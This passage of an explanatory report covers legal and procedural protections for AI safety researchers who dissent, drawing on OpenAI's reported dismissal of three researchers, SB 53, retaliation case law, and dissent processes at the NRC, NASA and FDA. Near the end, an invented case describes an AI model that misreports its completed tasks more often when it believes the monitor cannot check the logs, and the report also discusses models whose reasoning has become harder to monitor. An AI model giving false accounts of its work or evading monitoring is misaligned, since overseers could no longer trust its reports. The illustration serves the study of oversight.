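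By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

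On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

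| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and never shared the company's intellectual property |
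| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and never removed it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI leaders also cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

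All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni point out in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the researchers had a motive not to leak the story, because they were trying to persuade companies to agree on limits on such designs and the article undermined that work.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

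They addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, and posted it publicly on 8 October. The Journal quotes the same words from what it calls a letter to the board. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also complained of rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody had put the allegation to them.

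OpenAI responded the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its inquiry had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, agreed that the whole industry must commit to keeping models monitorable, and declined to discuss the details further. KJZZ reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had violated its policies more than once.

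The researchers think the stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that they had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

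On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. By late November, no public reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the researchers had been widely reported.

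The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators including METR.

### What is established and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an inquiry into how they handled information, and that some of them had used Signal to talk to an outside researcher. They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company and about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three leaked information. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the Journal describes a suspected leak about the design of OpenAI's models.

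OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, such as privacy or a wish not to reveal the secret again. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so they can't rebut it point by point. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. Their reaction shows how little they trust the company, but it isn't evidence about what was in the messages.

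The effect on colleagues is also hard to measure. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has a stake in the matter, but at least some colleagues have probably become more cautious.

The three were arguing about future designs, outside access and the pace of development, and are not known to have been appealing the rejection of a particular finding. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, mentions a closer parallel. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the release on schedule. They seem to have accepted the risk and gone ahead.

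### Which of their contacts SB 53 would have protected

All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees. SB 53 would then protect reasonable reports to their superiors about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act.

| Reported contact | Would SB 53 have protected it? |
|---|---|
| Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring | Possibly, if he told a superior about a specific and sufficiently grave danger |
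| Korbak's internal complaint that METR wouldn't get enough access | Probably not, unless he reasonably believed the restriction broke the Act |
| Balesni's talks with a board member and an executive | Suitable recipients, but a proposal about future designs may not reveal a specific present danger |
| Balesni's and Korbak's messages to Greenblatt | No, whether on Signal or on OpenAI's Slack |
| Wang's report that she had opened a sensitive email | Almost certainly not, because it concerned a security lapse |
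| The letter of October | It came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them |

Korbak's warnings have the best claim. The letter says he investigated why the chain of thought had become less useful for monitoring in Astra-class models, so he could have been describing a problem in an existing system. Much would depend on exactly what he said and to whom, and neither is public.

Wang may have a different protection. She signed a letter in July calling for slower AI development, and California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Asking the government to slow an industry could well count as political activity. But the researchers say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter, so her signature alone would not easily explain why the company dismissed her.

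### Earlier cases at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had warned board members about weak security. He said OpenAI had accused him of leaking a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that he was fired rather than warned because of his security memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

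The next month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

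In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements could illegally penalise people who reported concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI said it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May, and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the agreements, but OpenAI had not given them to his staff when he wrote to Altman that August. The SEC is not known to have acted on the complaint.

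OpenAI's critics treat these cases as a pattern. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the October dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators. This history justifies asking for evidence, but an employer with a poor record can still have a valid reason to dismiss a particular person.

### Keeping a record and staying within the rules

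The researcher in the invented case should write down the finding while they still have access to the data, because dismissal can end that access within minutes. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The record should stay on the company's systems and include the table, how the researcher measured the feature, how many features they tried, when they warned leadership and what leadership replied.

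The researcher can also keep a second, private record of dates, names, the channels used and the gist of each decision, without technical details. A lawyer could use it to reconstruct the order of events if the researcher lost access to everything else. Emailing the logs to a personal account would make the record more complete, but it would also give the company an easy reason to dismiss the researcher.

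The researcher should get written permission for outside contacts that names the recipient, the permitted subjects and the app to be used. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and checked with his managers throughout. If an email sets out exactly what his managers allowed, a court could compare it with his messages. Without one, the dispute may depend on what people remember of their conversations.

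Disappearing messages can protect secrets from hackers, but they can also destroy proof that an employee behaved properly. Once a lawsuit is foreseeable, both sides must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalize them for deleting messages.

The researcher should consult an independent lawyer before contacting anyone outside the company. The company's lawyers represent the company, even when they are friendly. The researcher should also call a lawyer before handing over a personal phone. California generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but they may ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct inquiry.

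### Proving retaliation

Suppose the researcher reports a misleading statement about the monitor to California's attorney general. Six weeks later the company dismisses the researcher, saying it has discovered that they copied the 1,000 logs to a personal laptop.

The researcher must first show that, more likely than not, the report was protected and was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning it played some part in the decision. The researcher also needs evidence that whoever made the decision knew or suspected who had made the report, so a successfully anonymous report is harder to connect to a later dismissal. A dismissal soon after the report also helps the researcher's case. For reports under the general whistleblower law, another section of the Labor Code presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut this.

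The burden then moves to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This much higher standard means roughly that the claim must be highly probable. The company would have a strong defence if it had dismissed two other engineers for copying logs, but the defence would look weak if it had only warned them.

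California's Supreme Court confirmed these steps for the general whistleblower law in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. He complained to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that this explanation was a pretext, but the state Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. An employer with a genuine reason can still lose if it would not have acted on that reason alone. SB 53 contains the same two steps.

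If one of the three OpenAI researchers sued under SB 53, the company would probably have to produce the evidence it has kept private. But the researcher would first have to show that a protected report, such as a warning to an executive, contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed the researcher for the Signal messages alone.

### What a court can award, and when to ask

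SB 53 lets a covered employee ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order might return the researcher to work before the model's release. It would not stop the company from dismissing them for unrelated conduct or require anyone to rerun the experiment.

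Monetary awards usually come later. Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee can recover lost pay and other damages, legal fees, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. SB 53's chapter provides for injunctions and legal fees but doesn't list damages, so a lawyer would normally add claims under the general law and under the courts' rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Under that rule, the employee may also recover punitive damages if the employer's conduct was especially bad.

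| Claim | Where it starts | Usual deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's chapter on employees | State court | Not stated; probably three years | Injunction, legal fees |
| California's general whistleblower law | State court or the Labor Commissioner | Three years in court, possibly one for the penalty; one year with the Commissioner | Reinstatement, damages, penalty, legal fees |
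| Dismissal against public policy | State court | Two years | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | US Labor Department | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | Generally six years, or three after learning the key facts | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |

Unvested equity, shares that an employee earns only by staying until a set date, may be worth more than everything else a dismissed researcher could claim. The California Supreme Court held in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) that a stockbroker who resigned before his restricted shares vested could not claim them as unpaid wages. A researcher would instead have to claim the lost shares as damages and prove that they would have stayed until the shares vested.

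Suppose the researcher had $2 million of shares due to vest evenly over four years, and found a job with similar pay and equity after one year. The loss might be $500,000 of shares, plus a year's salary. The maximum penalty for one violation, $10,000, would be 2% of the value of the lost shares, so it would hardly deter a large developer. Anthropic's shares are easy to value now that they trade publicly, but the parties could argue at length over the value of shares in a private company.

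Many American employers also require staff to agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Courts generally enforce these agreements under federal law, and SB 53 does not exempt its claims from them. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts retaliation claims brought under it, so a researcher punished for reporting that a listed company misled investors could take the claim to court. Arbitration can be quicker, but it is normally private and leaves little room for appeal. A researcher considering a lawsuit should first check whether they have signed such an agreement.

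### How retaliation claims end

No court is known to have decided a retaliation claim under SB 53, so the available figures on how often employees win come from older laws. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Many lost on legal points, such as missing what was then a 90-day deadline or working for a company the law didn't cover. These rates probably understate a well-advised employee's chances today, because they leave out settlements and Congress has since lengthened the deadline and widened the law's coverage.

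Employees do better in arbitration, but their results are still modest. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Alexander Colvin examined cases from 2003 to 2007. Employees won 21.4% of those that reached a decision, and the median award to those who won was $36,500. The cases covered employment disputes of all kinds, and most of the employees earned less than $100,000 a year, so a highly paid AI researcher's award could be much larger.

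Even a strong claim can take years to resolve. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012 after he complained of pressure to skew his reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court overturned the verdict, the US Supreme Court ruled for him in 2024, and the appeals court overturned the verdict again in 2025 because of an error in the jury instructions. An AI developer could train and retire several generations of models in that time.

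Many claims settle earlier, often on confidential terms. A settlement could replace the researcher's lost equity in full, but the company might require the researcher to keep quiet about the dispute in return. SB 53 would still prevent the company from blocking a covered employee's protected report to the attorney general, so the researcher's lawyer should make sure the settlement expressly preserves that right.

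## How other technical fields hear an overruled expert

A court can compensate a researcher for a dismissal, but it won't test the model. Several agencies that oversee nuclear plants, spacecraft and medicines have written procedures for hearing experts whose managers overrule them. An expert can use these procedures to argue that a technical decision is wrong even if nobody broke a rule, so they suit a dispute about what a feature means much better than a misconduct hotline does.

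However, these agencies are public bodies, and none of their procedures provides a fully outside judge. The people who review a dissent mostly work for the same agency as those who rejected it.

### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Its staff can object to a draft through a "non-concurrence" process. Once the agency has taken a position, staff can file a differing professional opinion, which is the kind of process an overruled AI researcher would need. The NRC (2023) set out the following steps in a directive, and a revision in March 2026 greatly shortened the timetable.

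Employees and contractors can file an opinion, except for the commissioners and a few people in confidential or policy-making posts. They should normally raise the matter with managers first. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file for them, but the programme doesn't accept fully anonymous opinions. Allegations of misconduct go to the agency's inspector general.

The filer describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and lists the expertise needed to judge the matter. The filer can also name possible panel members in order of preference. A programme manager then checks that the opinion is eligible and may try to settle the disagreement informally.

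The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position.

The panel meets the filer and drafts a summary of the issues. The filer can correct the summary, which helps keep the panel from substituting an easier question. Members can then read records, interview staff and consult outside experts, such as those at national laboratories. They should ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives.

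The panel's conclusions are not binding. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and may be defending their own staff's work, which is the procedure's main weakness. But that official must give the decision and the reasons for it in writing, even when rejecting the panel's advice.

A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office involved reports to them. Contractors cannot appeal. The result of the appeal is final. Filers must do any work that follows from the decision, even if they still disagree with it.

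When the case closes, the filer can ask managers to publish the file, which contains the original opinion, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. The official who decided the case makes the final decision on what to release. The public can also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act.

Under the 2023 targets, the first decision would take up to 135 business days and an appeal 77 more. Adding the 15 days for filing the appeal gives 227 business days, or about 45 weeks.

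### Two NRC cases

A 2008 case at the NRC resembles the dispute over the invented finding. An employee thought the agency's review of a long-standing safety problem had focused too much on whether plants complied with the rules and too little on whether they had fixed the problem. A researcher whose company followed its safety framework without testing its own explanation would have much the same complaint. The NRC appointed a three-person panel that included Rob Tregoning, whom the employee had proposed. The case went to appeal in summer 2009, and the NRC (2010) released the file the following June.

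Panels sometimes contradict their colleagues. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerns an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant. The filer objected to how the agency had assessed the plant's own review of the problem. The panel wrote that it could not understand why the agency had found part of that review appropriate, and it upheld the objection on that point.

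### What the NRC's record shows

In an assessment of the programme, the NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions filed since 2004. It had issued 24 decisions, and one filer had withdrawn. The assessment doesn't record how many filers persuaded the agency to change its position.

The NRC also surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views. Eight considered the panel knowledgeable and independent, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. The survey excluded filers who had since left the agency and may have been less content.

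Other staff were more nervous. In a wider survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to use the process. 18% worried that using it could harm their careers, and 46% weren't sure whether it would.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes how staff who had raised formal objections, apparently through the non-concurrence process, fared much worse. Three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. It is unclear whether these figures cover everyone who objected or only those who felt they had suffered for it.

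A later internal study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but found no conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive. It found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, read the same study as proof of a serious problem. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he points out that only 68% of employees surveyed in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and that 20% had heard of a colleague getting a negative reaction within the past year.

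Both readings can be true, because a few cases can frighten many people. Congress took the matter seriously enough to require the NRC to report on its response to the study, but staff at a private AI company have no such overseer.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an NRC review that gathered more than 400 concerns, found that filers mostly worried about whether the dissent process worked, while decision-makers mostly worried about how much effort it took. Interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. That is a respectable aim, but an expert who files because a reactor may be unsafe wants more than a formal answer.

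The managers' concern has since prevailed. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC now aims to decide a differing professional opinion within 11 to 21 business days. Staff rank each case by its safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the case full time. In two trials the NRC took an average of 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrence cases, so they provide little evidence of how well a panel can review a settled position at that speed.

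### NASA's formal dissent after Columbia

A piece of foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia*'s left wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to look for damage, but managers did not try to get them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, then decided not to send it. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February and all seven astronauts died.

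The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. It recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, which was responsible for schedules and budgets. NASA then separated technical authority from programme management and strengthened its procedure for dissent.

Under NASA's procedure, a team member who disagrees with a decision can ask for a formal review at a higher level. The two sides write a joint paper setting out the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations. The paper goes to the next level of management and technical authority, and the dissenter can appeal all the way to NASA's administrator. A manager may sometimes proceed at risk before the dispute is resolved, but must inform the level above.

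The joint paper would help in the invented case because both sides would have to write down the figures they accept and admit that nobody has measured task difficulty.

NASA's procedure lets a dissenter take an objection to the top of the agency but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching *Discovery* until the agency had redesigned another part of the fuel tank's foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections in the launch paperwork but accepted the decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* landed safely, but the objections may still have been reasonable, because even risky launches usually succeed.

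### Scientific disputes at the Food and Drug Administration

Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can record their disagreement in a product's official file. If discussion with supervisors fails, they can use the dispute procedure of their centre (the drug centre, for example) and then appeal to an agency-wide board led by the chief scientist. That board mainly examines whether the centre followed its procedures and gave the dissenter a fair hearing. The commissioner makes the final decision.

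The best-known case concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy whose main evidence came from a trial of only 12 boys. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it over her reviewers' objections. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had concluded that the evidence was inadequate, appealed. The board's chair shared his doubts, but Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock and the agency approved the drug.

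Unger lost, but the FDA published the main documents, so doctors and other scientists could read his reasons alongside Woodcock's. An overruled AI researcher has no comparable way to put a technical objection on the public record.

According to Harrison's comparison of dissent programmes, an FDA ombudsman handled differing opinions, and a decision-maker who rejected a recommendation had to write a memo explaining why. The FDA's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions more visible. The FDA and NASA measured how well their processes performed only through surveys, so there is no good figure for how often dissenters turned out to be right.

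| Agency | Who reviews the dissent | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (2023 directive) | Normally a panel of three, one from the filer's list | Head of the office concerned; appeal to the executive director or commissioners | The case file, if the filer asks and managers agree |
| NASA | Higher managers and technical authorities | Successive levels, up to the administrator | No routine publication |
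| FDA | Supervisors, the centre's own procedure, then an agency board | Centre leadership; finally the commissioner | Sometimes the main documents |

### Proposals for AI companies

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to allow public criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.

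The independent organisation is the most useful part of the letter's proposal for an overruled researcher, because it could judge the science. But the letter didn't specify which organisation, what evidence it could see or what would happen after it reached a conclusion. Anonymity would also make a scientific review harder, because reviewers need to question the person who made the finding.

Later proposals fill some of these gaps. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, a healthy risk culture includes letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk. METR has proposed private staff interviews, which would help outside reviewers hear from a dissenter. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed wanted clear rules for such contacts.

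Anthropic has come closest to publishing a dissent. In 2025 it released a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team alongside its report on sabotage risk. That team was assigned to criticise the report, whereas an overruled researcher usually isn't asked for a critique. A company could easily extend the practice by letting the researcher add a signed paragraph to its next Risk Report, much as NASA's officials recorded their objections in 2006.

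None of these measures lets an overruled researcher convene a panel and nominate one of its members, and no frontier developer is publicly known to offer that. Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers breaches of its safety framework, and METR's access to the company doesn't oblige METR to review anyone's finding.

### The invented finding before a panel

The following procedure is an illustration, adapted from the NRC's to an AI company.

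The researcher files on the day leadership approves the release. The filing includes leadership's explanation, the researcher's objection, the table, and the number of features the researcher searched. In it, the researcher asks for reviewers who understand interpretability and experimental design, and suggests three.

A coordinator marks the case as urgent because the release is a week away. The company's rules postpone the release for up to 21 business days. The NRC's 2023 directive has no automatic pause, but without a pause the panel would probably report after the release.

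The chair is a senior scientist from a team that took no part in the release. The second member comes from the researcher's list, and the third works for an outside evaluator. The panel and the researcher agree on two questions to investigate, neither of which requires proving what the model intended: whether difficulty explains the misreports, and whether the model misreports less when a false report can't succeed.

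The panel receives the 1,000 logs, the measurements of the feature and access to the model. It counts the 40 misreports again, then selects 200 new tasks that take engineers about equally long to complete. The model does each task three times from a fresh start, once with the usual instructions, once with instructions to take special care over its report, and once with instructions stating that the monitor already has the complete log.

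In the simpler test, a model that knows about the log might merely become more careful. The second set of instructions deals with this ambiguity.

| Instructions for the same 200 tasks | Misreported tasks | Tasks with the feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 48 (24%) | 52 (26%) |
| Take special care | 44 (22%) | 50 (25%) |
| The monitor holds the complete log | 10 (5%) | 12 (6%) |

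Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the tasks are the same in every row. Asking for care made almost no difference, while removing the benefit of a false report cut misreports by about four fifths. If leadership had been right that the feature tracked difficulty, it would have been active about equally often in every row, and asking for care would probably have helped about as much as mentioning the log.

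The result doesn't prove that the model planned to deceive anyone. Training might have made it give false accounts by reflex unless a log is mentioned. The panel therefore reports that the model gives false accounts more often when it has no reason to think the monitor can check them, and that the cause is unknown. The panel also says the company shouldn't rely on the monitor alone.

At the NRC, the head of the office responsible for the disputed position would normally decide what to do next. In an AI company, that could be the executive who approved the release, so this version gives the decision to an executive who wasn't involved. If she accepts the panel's finding but still allows the release, for example because staff can check the logs of important tasks, she must write down that reason.

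The researcher appeals to the board's safety committee, arguing that nobody knows how often staff read the logs. The committee can order a count, delay the release or uphold the decision. Whatever the committee decides, the company publishes the panel's main numbers and both sets of reasons, but not the feature's location in the model.

The researcher would get a competent review of the evidence, partly by an outsider. The dispute would move from what the finding means to how much risk is acceptable, which the company's own executives and directors would still decide.

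### Objections from the companies' side

The panel adds little risk of leaks, since two of its members already work at the company and the third can sign a confidentiality agreement. Publication is riskier, because the details could help rivals or people who want to misuse the model. The NRC has a similar problem with security information and companies' proprietary data, so it redacts or withholds files. An AI company could do the same, but it would be tempted to redact embarrassing facts too, so the outside member should see the full version and be free to object publicly to unjustified redactions.

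Delay is a more serious objection. Mike King, the NRC's executive director, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve issues, many of which were "not all that safety significant". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argues that differing views need to be heard but shouldn't consume disproportionate resources. A pause of 21 business days, just over four weeks, can matter a great deal to a developer whose competitors release models every month.

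Ranking cases by importance would help, but whoever ranks them could prejudge the dispute. In the invented case, leadership would rate the finding as minor because it considers the misreports mistakes. The coordinator should therefore rank each case by how serious the problem would be if the researcher were right. A false report about a software test might then justify one reviewer for two days, while a concealed copy of a customer's passwords might justify a full panel.

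An employee who opposes a release for other reasons could also file just to delay it, especially if filing triggers a pause. The company could limit each release to one pause and, as the NRC does, reject repeat filings that contain no new evidence. Like the NRC, it should still ignore motives, since someone who wants a delay may have found a real fault.

The NRC's experience suggests that the number of filings would be manageable. King said staff used the agency's two formal routes about ten times a year or fewer, although it makes thousands of decisions. But some staff may hold back out of fear, and AI researchers might file more often because their field has fewer settled methods.

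Qualified reviewers may be the hardest thing to find. A developer might employ only a few dozen people who can interpret a model's features, and many of them will have worked on the release or report to someone who did. The NRC allows smaller panels and outside experts, but a specialist from a rival AI company could learn valuable secrets, and the independent evaluators have few staff to spare. Universities could supply some reviewers if developers cleared them in advance. If a company can't find three suitable people for a dispute as narrow as the invented one, it could reasonably start with two, since two people are enough to run the experiment.
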